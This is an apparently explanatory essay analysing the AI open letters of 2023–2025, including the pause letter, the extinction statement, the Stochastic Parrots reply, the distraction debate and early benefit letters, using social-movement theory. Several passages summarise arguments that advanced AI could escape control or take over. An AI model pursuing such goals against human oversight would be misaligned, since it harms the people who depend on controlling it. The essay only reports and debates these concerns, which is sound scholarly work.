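# Rival open letters on AI, 2023 to 2026: who signed them, what they left out and what they changed

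## What are the rival AI letters, and how can they be analysed?

An open letter is a public statement that several people sign and address, at least in name, to someone with power, such as a government, an industry or sometimes the whole world. Scientists, executives, campaigners and investors have used such letters to argue about artificial intelligence (AI) since March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought large language models to a mass public. Some are warning letters, whose main message is that AI poses a danger needing action, while others are benefit letters, which mainly emphasise the gains from AI or what would be lost by restricting it.

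| Date | Statement | Organiser | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with risks from technology | Pause training of strongest models |
| 30 May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit | Treat AI as extinction risk |
| 30 June 2023 | Open letter on the European Union's draft AI Act | Executives of European companies | Draft law threatens European competitiveness |
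| July 2023 | Open letter on AI as a force for good | BCS, the British professional body for computing | AI benefits people, given standards |
| 16 October 2023 | The Techno-Optimist Manifesto | Marc Andreessen, a US venture capitalist and its sole author | More technology solves material problems |
| 31 October 2023 | Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness | Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser | Openness makes AI models safer |
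| March 2024 | Build AI for a Better Future | SV Angel, a US venture capital firm | Build AI to improve lives |
| 4 June 2024 | A Right to Warn about Advanced AI | Current and former employees of AI companies | Let insiders report AI dangers |
| September 2024 | Europe Needs Regulatory Certainty on AI | Meta, owner of Facebook | Fragmented rules hold Europe back |
| July 2025 | "Stop the clock" letter on the AI Act | EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of European companies | Delay Europe's AI Act duties |
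| 22 September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Three research and policy groups in France and the United States | Agree international limits by 2026 |
| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until demonstrably safe |

The exchange continued in the summer of 2026. By then it concerned open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and how fast companies should develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

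Sociologists can use frame analysis to study how the letters' signatories present the issue, and the theory of countermovements to study how each side shapes the other. Both questions are separate from who is right about AI.

### Frames

Scholars of social movements took the idea of a frame from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who wrote in 1974 of "schemata of interpretation", the patterns people use to locate, recognise and name what happens around them. The communication scholar Robert Entman used the word more narrowly in his 1993 article *Framing*. He wrote that to frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more prominent in a text, to promote a definition of the problem, a view of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. He added that what a writer omits may guide an audience as much as what the writer includes.

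David Snow and Robert Benford argued in 1988 that campaigners build frames on purpose, to recruit supporters, win over bystanders and discourage opponents. Their later survey of the research, *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000), describes three framing tasks. In diagnostic framing, campaigners name a problem and say who or what is to blame. In prognostic framing, they propose a remedy and a plan for carrying it out. In motivational framing, they give people a reason to act.

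The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is an example. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence policy researcher, drafted a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The campaign's diagnosis was that the arms race made war more likely. Its remedy was for both sides to stop at once, which was simple enough to put on a ballot paper. In 1982 most of the US states that held a referendum on it voted in favour. The reason to act was that the danger was near and large.

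Peace groups that agreed on the danger still disagreed about its cause. Benford studied the wider disarmament movement of the 1980s and found groups variously blaming a general decline in morality, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, or one or both of the superpowers. A group's diagnosis tends to narrow the range of remedies that its members find reasonable. An activist who blames the arms industry, for example, will not be content with a treaty that leaves the industry's contracts alone.

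Benford also recorded the reasons activists gave each other for taking part. They said that the threat was severe and urgent, that action could do a lot of good, and that it was right to act. These reasons sometimes conflicted. The more activists dwelt on the severity and urgency of the threat, the less they felt able to do anything about it, and they dealt with this by appealing to duty.

A frame dispute is a disagreement among people who all want change about the diagnosis of a problem or its remedy. Counterframing is an opponent's attempt to rebut or replace a movement's account of the problem. Campaigners often respond by restating their case, and some prepare for it beforehand. Students in the Chinese democracy movement of 1989 expected the state to call them counter-revolutionaries, so they presented their demands as reform and drew on traditional stories of self-sacrifice and devotion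 to the community.

The distinction is needed for AI because many critics of the warning letters do not side with the industry. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, sort the debate into three camps: people who fear that AI will end in human extinction, "accelerationists" who want its development unleashed, and critical scholars who point to surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias in systems already in use. The critical scholars reject the extinction scenario but want regulation, so their disagreement with the organisers of the warning letters is a frame dispute. An accelerationist who calls the whole alarm irrational is counterframing, though the labels "for" and "against" alone would group both objections together.

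Disagreements over remedies can split a movement into separate wings. Herbert Haines, who studied the American campaign against the death penalty, found abolitionists, who wanted to end the punishment, working alongside litigators, who tried to save their clients one at a time. In earlier work on the civil rights movement, Haines had examined the radical flank effect, which is the help or harm that a movement's radicals bring to its moderates. Radicals can help by making the moderates' demands look reasonable, so that officials or donors turn to the moderates, but they can also do harm if the public judges the whole movement by its most extreme members. Haines found that civil rights radicals helped the moderates at least financially, as outside funding for moderate organisations rose when radical ones became more prominent.

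### Countermovements

Researchers long studied organised opponents of social change separately from social movements. Simin Fadaee, in the opening chapter of Derichs and Fennert's *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014), traces how the concept of a countermovement developed. In 1980, Tahi Mottl defined a countermovement as resisting social change, not necessarily a particular movement. Later writers defined it by its opposition to a rival movement. Here, the term means organised collective action that arises in response to a movement and opposes its aims. Fadaee adds that a countermovement must have the organisation and persistence of a movement, so a stray protest or an angry crowd does not qualify.

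The phrase "in response" needs care, because the views behind a countermovement can be older than the movement it opposes. Mayer Zald, one of the founders of the field, pointed out that opposition to abortion existed, and was written into law, long before anyone campaigned for abortion rights. In *Macro Issues in the Theory of Social Movements* (1979), he therefore describes a latent countermovement, a set of preferences that becomes active when a movement starts to win. The same caution applies to AI, because enthusiasm for technology and dislike of regulation are much older than the first warning letter.

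The fullest account of when a countermovement forms comes from David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, in a 1996 article on movements, countermovements and political opportunity. They give three conditions:

- the movement shows signs of success;
- its goals threaten the interests of some group;
- political allies are available to help the opposition organise.

People have little reason to organise against a campaign that is failing or that doesn't threaten their interests. Allies in office or in political parties give opponents somewhere to take their complaints. Meyer and Staggenborg add that opposition is more likely to last when its leaders can present the dispute as one about larger values. Zald and Bert Useem noted in 1987 that a successful movement also shows its opponents that collective action works.

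The interests at stake are often commercial. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) traces the opposition to limits on carbon emissions from the 1980s onwards. It describes corporations, trade associations, conservative think tanks, foundations, lobbyists and public relations firms that coordinated loosely and worked to different time horizons. Some of the opposition also came from ranchers and miners who resented federal control of western land, and some from a free-market movement that saw any large intervention in the economy as a threat to liberty. A signature on a statement rarely shows whether the signatory was motivated by money or conviction.

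The same theory leads to expectations about timing, venue and tactics. On timing, opposition should appear after the movement's first successes, but two findings complicate this. In *Strange Bedfellows*, Dorf and Tarrow describe how opponents of same-sex marriage in the United States mobilised in anticipation, and so helped to bring the issue into public life before the gay rights movement had made it a priority. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, a study of groups formed between 1990 and 2018 to oppose action on climate change, argues that state policy is a particularly strong trigger for opposition because it raises costs for identifiable people and gives them a definite target. A benefit letter published soon after a warning letter may therefore be a response to a bill that was before a parliament at the time.

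Meyer and Staggenborg expect each side to follow the other into a venue such as the courts, and the side that loses there to look for another venue where its chances are better. A country with many levels of government offers many venues, so the contest can go on for decades. Zald gave an example from the 1970s: after the Supreme Court ruled for abortion rights, opponents turned to whether federal money could pay for abortions. For AI, the possible venues include the United States Congress, the state legislatures, the European Union and international summits. In this framework, a dispute over preemption, by which a US federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, is a dispute over the venue itself.

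Each side chooses its tactics partly in response to the other. Meyer and Staggenborg (2008), in *Opposing movement strategies in U.S. abortion politics*, tested this on events reported in the *New York Times* between 1959 and 1996, and concluded that both political opportunities and the opposing movement's actions affected strategy. The two sides' tactics can still differ. Zald found it hard to imagine supporters of nuclear power, who had trade associations and engineers, marching on Washington as its opponents had done.

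The same imbalance is better documented for guns. The study *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* covers 26 American gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but the gun rights groups had steadier revenue, kept growing for longer and depended far less on the news. Comparing the two sides only in weeks when guns were front-page news would have missed this difference. Comparing only AI letters runs a similar risk, because a letter is a way to get attention and some organisations have other ways to get what they want.

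### The open letter as a tactic

Charles Tilly, a historian and sociologist of protest, argued that people in movements try to show those in power that they have worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. An open letter can easily display the first three. Eminent signatories lend it their standing, a common text shows that people who disagree about much else agree about this, and the list can run to thousands. A letter is weaker evidence of commitment, because signing takes a minute and obliges the signatory to nothing afterwards, though an employee who signs against an employer risks more.

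The letters persuade readers mainly because of who signed them. Benford and Snow report that peace groups in the 1980s put former members of the defence establishment on their platforms, including an admiral, Eugene Carroll, because audiences find a warning more credible from someone they might expect to reassure them. A chief executive who warns about the company's own product has a similar advantage, but also invites suspicion of an ulterior motive.

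Open letters are cheap to produce, so opponents can copy the tactic within days. Businesses were familiar with it long before AI. In the 1970s E. Bruce Harrison, a public relations specialist who had helped the chemical industry respond to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, assembled an American coalition of corporations, contractors and labour unions that opposed some kinds of environmental control. According to Brulle and Aronczyk, Harrison drafted a "declaration of principles" for the coalition and used it to recruit more members.

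The obvious precedent for the warning letters is the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented in London on 9 July 1955. It had eleven signatories, nine of whom already held Nobel prizes. Albert Einstein had signed it about a week before he died that April. Russell sought signatories from both sides of the Cold War, and they included Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French communist, and Leopold Infeld, who worked in communist Poland. The signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. They also called on scientists to confer, which led in 1957 to the first of the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from the rival blocs discussed arms control in private. The conferences were a modest but traceable result of the manifesto, and they came about because someone organised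 a meeting after it was signed.

### Questions to put to each letter

Comparison needs the same questions for every text. Oldenburg and Papyshev put four groups of questions to one foundational text from each of their camps: what future its authors imagine, whom they see as winners and losers, how AI fits into the history of technology, and whether they regard its course as inevitable or open to human choice. The questions suit manifestos, whose authors have room to describe a future. Many of the AI statements are much shorter, and some consist of a single sentence. The framing tasks give a plainer set:

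1. What is the problem?
2. Who or what caused it?
3. What should be done?
4. Who should do it?
5. Why now?
6. What have the signatories left out?

In the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, the problem is that hydrogen bombs could make a world war fatal to humanity, and the matter is urgent because the weapon is new. The signatories deliberately blame nobody in particular, since half of them would not have signed a text that accused Washington or Moscow. The remedy is for governments to renounce war, under pressure from the public. In any open letter, a precise diagnosis and a precise remedy each drive some signatories away, so a long and varied list of names usually goes with a text that has few specifics.

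The question about omissions is the easiest to abuse, because every author leaves out almost everything. An omission counts as an exclusion only if the matter was in dispute when the signatories published and other statements had already raised it. For example, the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 does not demand a halt to nuclear tests. That is an exclusion, because Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, had publicly called for one in April 1954. The manifesto also does not mention nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet, but that omission is not an exclusion because scientists first worked out the theory in the 1980s.

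The rule identifies what is missing but not why. Signatories may have thought a matter unimportant, left it out to keep a coalition together, or preferred that nobody discuss it. Drafts, interviews or the organisers' own accounts sometimes settle which reason applied; otherwise the motive remains a guess. Leaving a matter out of a text of several pages is also better evidence of the authors' priorities than leaving it out of a single sentence.

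### Effects on attention, officials and law

People who ask whether a letter "worked" may mean different things. The letter may have changed the agenda, meaning the issues that the press, the public or officials pay attention to. It may have changed what officials say and do, for example by prompting a hearing, a summit or an executive order. Or it may have changed the text of a law. One kind of success may not lead to another. Brulle and Aronczyk judged that no meaningful action had come from the more than 600 hearings on climate change that the United States Congress had held by the time they wrote, or from the hundreds of bills its members had introduced.

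Each kind of effect needs its own evidence. Counts of news stories and opinion polls can show a change in attention, although it is hard to separate a letter's effect from that of a striking new product released in the same weeks, as often happens. Speeches and official documents that name a letter show that officials noticed it, but not that it influenced them. For effects on law, the most suitable method is process tracing, which follows the documents and decisions that link a cause to an outcome, such as successive drafts of a clause and the record of who proposed each change. Benefit letters are harder to study this way because their signatories often want a rule delayed, weakened or never written, and there is little evidence of a clause that nobody drafted.

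Movement theory gives limited help in explaining political change. Kolb observes in *Protest and Opportunity* that its main branches, including framing, were developed to explain how movements arise and develop, and are of little use for identifying the several ways movements achieve political change. Benford and Snow concede a similar problem in research on framing contests, which tends to credit the winners with the more resonant frame when the main evidence of its resonance is that they won. The one systematic test they cite, a study of 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities, did find that a clear diagnosis or remedy contributed to success more consistently than organisation, tactics or political conditions. But those groups made claims on city authorities and kept pressing them, which most signatories of an open letter do not do.

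## What did the two warning letters of 2023 claim, and what did they leave out?

The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety published their warning letters nine weeks apart in the spring of 2023, and many people signed both. Only the first letter contains a detailed demand.

### The pause letter, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the strongest model then on the market. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

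*Pause Giant AI Experiments* opens with the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. A footnote cites twelve works in support, including both *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for fearing machines cleverer than people, and studies of the harm that existing language models do. It also cites press coverage in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, acknowledge the danger.

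"Pause Giant AI Experiments" argues that advanced AI needs planning that matches its importance, and that nobody is doing that planning. Instead, it says, AI labs are "locked in an out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control. It accuses no lab by name and blames the competition among them. In its FAQs, the institute says it believes the labs' leaders would like to pause but feel pressure to keep going. On that view, no lab can risk stopping alone, and even the companies would welcome a halt that covered them all. Nuclear freeze campaigners in the 1980s proposed a similar mutual halt to Washington and Moscow.

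The letter then asks four questions. Should we let machines fill our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? The first two concern things people could already see happening in 2023, while the last two concern a future that many researchers doubted. The letter does not rank them. People could sign it without believing in all four dangers, as long as they agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not settle such questions by themselves.

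"Pause Giant AI Experiments" says labs should develop powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, which places the burden of proof on the developer. It quotes OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of the computing power used to train them. The letter replies, "We agree. That point is now."

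"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause should be public, verifiable and include all the key actors, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. Work on weaker systems could continue, as could the use of products already on sale. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard taken from criminal law. The letter cites as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but these set a lower standard, requiring only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk".

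Alongside the pause, the letter calls for much faster development of AI governance, with seven measures as a minimum: new regulators, tracking of powerful systems and large stocks of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to handle the economic and political disruption. It ends hopefully, saying that humanity can enjoy a long "AI summer" and that society has paused dangerous technologies before. A footnote cites human cloning, changes to the human germline, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics. These examples of successful pauses may also prevent the powerlessness that Benford saw among peace activists.

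*Pause Giant AI Experiments* left two parts of its remedy unclear. It does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", the threshold for the pause. The Future of Life Institute answered in its FAQs that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some limit. The letter also calls for a pause of at least six months and for protocols that guarantee safety, without explaining what should happen if the protocols are not ready in time. The institute conceded in the FAQs that the governance measures would take longer than six months. By 12 April, its brief for governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), described the demand as a pause until the labs had such protocols in place. This was a different demand, because it had no end date.

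Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." He said his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. This was six months after publication, when no pause had happened, so his account may partly be hindsight, though it fits the vagueness of the threshold.

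### What the pause letter leaves out

The pause letter's clearest omission is the harm that AI was already causing. These harms were in dispute at the time, and the first work cited in the letter's footnotes is about them. The letter mentions propaganda, lost jobs and strain on democracy, but not discrimination by systems already in use, the low-paid workers who label training data and filter violent material, or the writers and artists whose work the companies used to train their models. It discusses jobs only as something that AI might eliminate.

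"Pause Giant AI Experiments" only partly addresses concentration of power. It objects to tech leaders deciding for everyone, but none of the seven measures it proposes would reduce the size or market power of the companies those leaders run.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" also leaves out who would enforce a pause. If the labs do not pause quickly, it calls on "governments" to step in, but it names no particular government, inspector or penalty. It says the pause should be "verifiable" but does not explain how anyone would check that the labs had stopped. One possible method had been proposed in August 2022, when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and several staff members of the AI company Anthropic suggested that governments monitor large-scale computing. The letter includes tracking of computing power in its list of longer-term governance measures but does not connect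 it to the pause. It also does not discuss whether rival countries would use the time to catch up. The Future of Life Institute said in its FAQs that six months would be too short for that.

The institute filled most of these gaps within three weeks. Its FAQs called discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, harm to workers and environmental damage "deeply concerning". Its policy brief recommended that governments require a risk assessment for access to large amounts of computing power, have chips alert regulators to unauthorised training runs, and hold developers of general-purpose systems strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault. So the organisers had views on the matters the letter left out. They probably wanted a text short enough for thousands to sign, though that is a guess. Those who signed the letter did not sign the brief.

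### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. It consists of one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

| Question | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | Powerful AI that its makers cannot understand or control | The risk of extinction from AI |
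| Who or what caused it? | A race between AI labs | No answer |
| What should be done? | Halt training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months, and regulate | "Mitigating", with no measure named |
| Who should do it? | The labs, or governments if the labs fail | No answer |
| Why now? | AI is becoming competitive with humans at general tasks | No answer |

Even the one complete answer can be read in several ways. The signatories do not specify whether the danger is an AI that escapes control, a terrorist using AI or a war that AI makes more likely. They also compare risks by priority rather than probability, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still hold that it deserves the attention given to nuclear war, because the loss would be so great. The organisers blurred this distinction, because the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023)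 puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a claim about its size.

According to its short preamble, the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concerns about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts held them. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. Researchers who worry in private may each believe that they are nearly alone, and a public list of names corrects that belief whatever the text above it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the centre hoped to bring the risk further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that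 people can raise in public without seeming absurd. Tegmark's stated goal for the pause letter was nearly the same.

The May statement's largest omission is policy of any kind. Licences, audits, liability and a pause were all under public discussion by the end of May, but the statement endorses none of them. It also leaves out present harms, labour and concentrated power. It doesn't mention the benefits of AI either, though the pause letter did. Kriti Sharma, founder of the organisation AI for Good, said in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) that the signatories were right to recognise the risks but that people should also look at what AI could do for access to justice and health care.

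The press release had room for more and is a better guide to the organisers' priorities. In it, Hendrycks mentions "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" and calls for guardrails, institutions and global action, but he gives no detail about any of them and again leaves out bias and labour.

### What the second text gave up, and what it gained

Few people at the leading labs signed the pause letter. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The one-sentence extinction statement has no nuance either, as Meyer pointed out, but it doesn't call for a pause, and Altman signed it. So did Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, along with senior people at Microsoft and Google. Meyer thought the lack of detail was a large part of the appeal, because the statement plays up the power of the technology without limiting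 what its makers may do next.

Roose reports that the statement was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks or the steps to prevent them. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," Hendrycks told Roose, because that "dilutes the message". He told *Fortune* that in a longer text "people might object to small details", and that the statement might inspire further thought about policy.

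Disagreement about remedies explains only part of the omission. Altman had already told the US Senate that government should intervene, and supported licences for the makers of the largest models. A week before the statement, he and two colleagues had proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The Future of Life Institute also wanted licences and a similar agency. Its response, *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023), published the same day as the statement, strongly supports the sentence and then recommends treaties, licensing, audits before large training runs, restrictions on publishing the most powerful models openly, and a pause. Altman might therefore have signed a statement that asked for licences, though perhaps not every other signatory would have. The pause was the proposal Altman had publicly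 objected to.

The second letter's shorter text may not fully explain why executives who avoided the first letter signed it. In the nine weeks between the two, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, left Google to speak freely, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden to discuss regulation. By late May executives could warn about AI more easily, and some who avoided the first letter might have signed a longer second one.

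The short text also drew a critic of the pause letter. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, co-wrote one of the twelve works cited in that letter's first footnote. In March she objected to the citation, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Her research concerned how AI already in use could affect decisions on climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told the agency. Two months later she signed the extinction statement. Nothing in its 22 words conflicts with her position, because the signatories do not say that AI must be more intelligent than people to pose a risk of extinction.

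### The reply from the authors of "Stochastic Parrots"

The first work cited in the pause letter's footnote is a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. It criticised the drive to build ever larger language models, which it described as systems that string together likely sequences of words without understanding them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the letter on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They published it through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google in a dispute over the 2021 paper.

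They accept some of the letter's points: they had already proposed watermarks for synthetic media, and they agree that unelected tech leaders should not make decisions about AI. But they reject its diagnosis of the harms, which they say "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They name three that are already happening: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, synthetic media that spread falsehood and reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They describe the race between labs as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which they say regulators can change.

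They regard the language of "digital minds" as part of the harm. It exaggerates what the products can do, which encourages people to trust them too much, and it makes the machine seem responsible for what its builders did. They trace the language to longtermism, the view that the very distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and call that a dangerous ideology. They also object to the letter's hopeful ending, because the promise of time to "adapt" suggests that society must adjust to whatever the companies build. Another objection is to the footnote on earlier pauses, which lists eugenics among the technologies the letter calls "potentially catastrophic", although eugenics has done real harm since the 19th century.

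They call for regulation that enforces transparency. Companies would have to disclose when people are looking at synthetic media, document their training data and model designs, and be accountable for what their products produce. They go further than the letter on who should decide, arguing that academics should not do so either, since many depend on Silicon Valley for money. They want the people affected to have a say, including immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work the companies took, and gig workers.

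The two sides agree more than their tone suggests, since both want binding rules, labels on synthetic media and legal responsibility for harm. The claim that the pause letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" goes too far, because the letter raises machine-made propaganda and proposes watermarks against it, as the reply acknowledges. The criticism is accurate on labour, data and corporate power.

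The reply has gaps too. It takes no position on whether labs should halt the training of larger models, and it calls the long-term risks "hypothetical" without arguing that they are small. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024), by a mathematician who signed the pause letter, sets out the argument that the reply would have to answer. That argument has three premises: machines could far exceed people in the abilities needed to take control, this could happen fairly soon, and such machines may pursue goals very different from ours unless someone makes sure otherwise. Häggström complains that critics rarely explain which premise is false.

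One reason critics give is that networks trained to generate probable text cannot be self-aware. According to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, this is why none of the 2021 paper's concerns was about AI that is too powerful. Häggström's argument requires only ability and goals, not self-awareness. But critics can fairly reply that those who predict a catastrophe that has never happened bear the burden of proof, and that the letter's footnote does not meet it.

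The Future of Life Institute quickly answered the charge of neglect, writing that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". On the charge of hype, it said that it assumed human-level AI to be possible and might be wrong. Tegmark told Reuters that citing a paper implied only that its authors supported the sentence in question. That did not satisfy Dori-Hacohen or Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots". "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters. When the extinction statement drew the same criticism, TIME quoted Hendrycks as saying that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice is "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'".

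### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have generalised the complaint, arguing that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI does now. The editors of *Nature* made this argument in June 2023, and *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The argument combines an empirical claim, that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other, with a value claim, that the danger gaining attention deserves it less. Evidence about attention can't settle the value claim, which depends partly on whether the extinction risk is real. Häggström concedes that if the risk is imaginary, moving resources away from it makes sense.

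On the empirical question, Häggström points out that critics assume there is a fixed amount of attention. Warnings about extinction might instead interest people in AI and society more broadly, and some of that interest might go to bias or surveillance. Either outcome is possible, so somebody has to measure the effect.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. They divided participants at random into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the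 style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ.

They ran the first study in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Participants came from Prolific, an online panel, in samples balanced for ideology and gender. They rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If the distraction claim is right, people who had read about extinction should rate the immediate harms lower than the control group did.

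| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
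| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

Reading about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Of the seven results on immediate harms, six are positive, but only one of those is statistically significant. The seventh, the rating of impact in the second study, fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and narrowly missed significance. The drop did not recur in the larger third study. It may have been chance, or it may depend on the procedure, since each person rated one statement of each type in the second study and all of them in the third.

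In every group of the third study, people rated immediate harms above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, but rated the two about equally for impact. If they had taken the question literally, an outcome that threatens human existence should have scored far higher than biased decisions, so the impact rating may not have measured quite what the researchers intended.

The article's title claims more than its findings support. A result that could easily be due to chance does not prove that there is no effect, and the article's own conclusion is that there was no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Hoes gave a fair and still more careful reading in a University of Zurich release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. Häggström cites supporting evidence from an earlier experiment by Friedrich,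 in which people who had first read about AI safety were more willing to back action on problems such as bias.

The design also limits what the experiments can show about the letters. Participants rated each harm on its own scale, so they could raise every rating at once. The critics' claim is mostly about choices made with limited space, time or money, such as which stories newspapers run, which witnesses lawmakers call and which research gets funded. Participants also read five headlines on one occasion, a year after the letters appeared, whereas readers in 2023 saw such stories for months, alongside competing ones. The experiments do count against one version of the claim, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias.

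Evidence about institutions is thinner. Häggström also describes a study by Grunewald that tracked several measures of the attention and money going to AI ethics after the letters of spring 2023 and found a substantial increase over the rest of the year. Products such as ChatGPT were also spreading in those months, so the letters may have had little to do with the increase. Among lawmakers, at least one committee, in Britain's House of Lords, was still paying attention to nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and child abuse material. It called the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from those dangers.

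*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the article that reports the committee's view, also argues that wealthy countries' talk of existential risk harms poorer ones by increasing investment in the digital economy. A survey of the public cannot test this objection, because the harm would come through investors' decisions and could happen while ordinary readers remained as worried about bias as ever.

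Some campaigners now also complain that the extinction frame does not move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has failed to produce lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and see no connection to their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Relationships and mental health do not appear in either 2023 letter.

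## What did the benefit letters of 2023 to 2025 claim, and what did they leave out?

The British computing body BCS began collecting signatures for a letter against "AI doom" on 7 June 2023, eight days after the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. The letter is one of seven prominent benefit letters that companies, investors and professional groups published between June 2023 and July 2025. Two praise AI in general terms, two defend the open release of AI models, and three argue that European rules are causing Europe to lose its place in the industry.

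### Praise for AI in general

The BCS letter came out on 18 July 2023 with more than 1,370 signatories, according to Fortune (2023). They included Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, and Polly Curtis, head of the think tank Demos. BCS's *Sign our open letter on the future of AI* addresses it to the British government and industry. In three sentences, the signatories say that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and that it will do good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". They add that Britain can help set professional and technical standards for people who work on AI, supported by a code of conduct, international collaboration and "fully resourced regulation".

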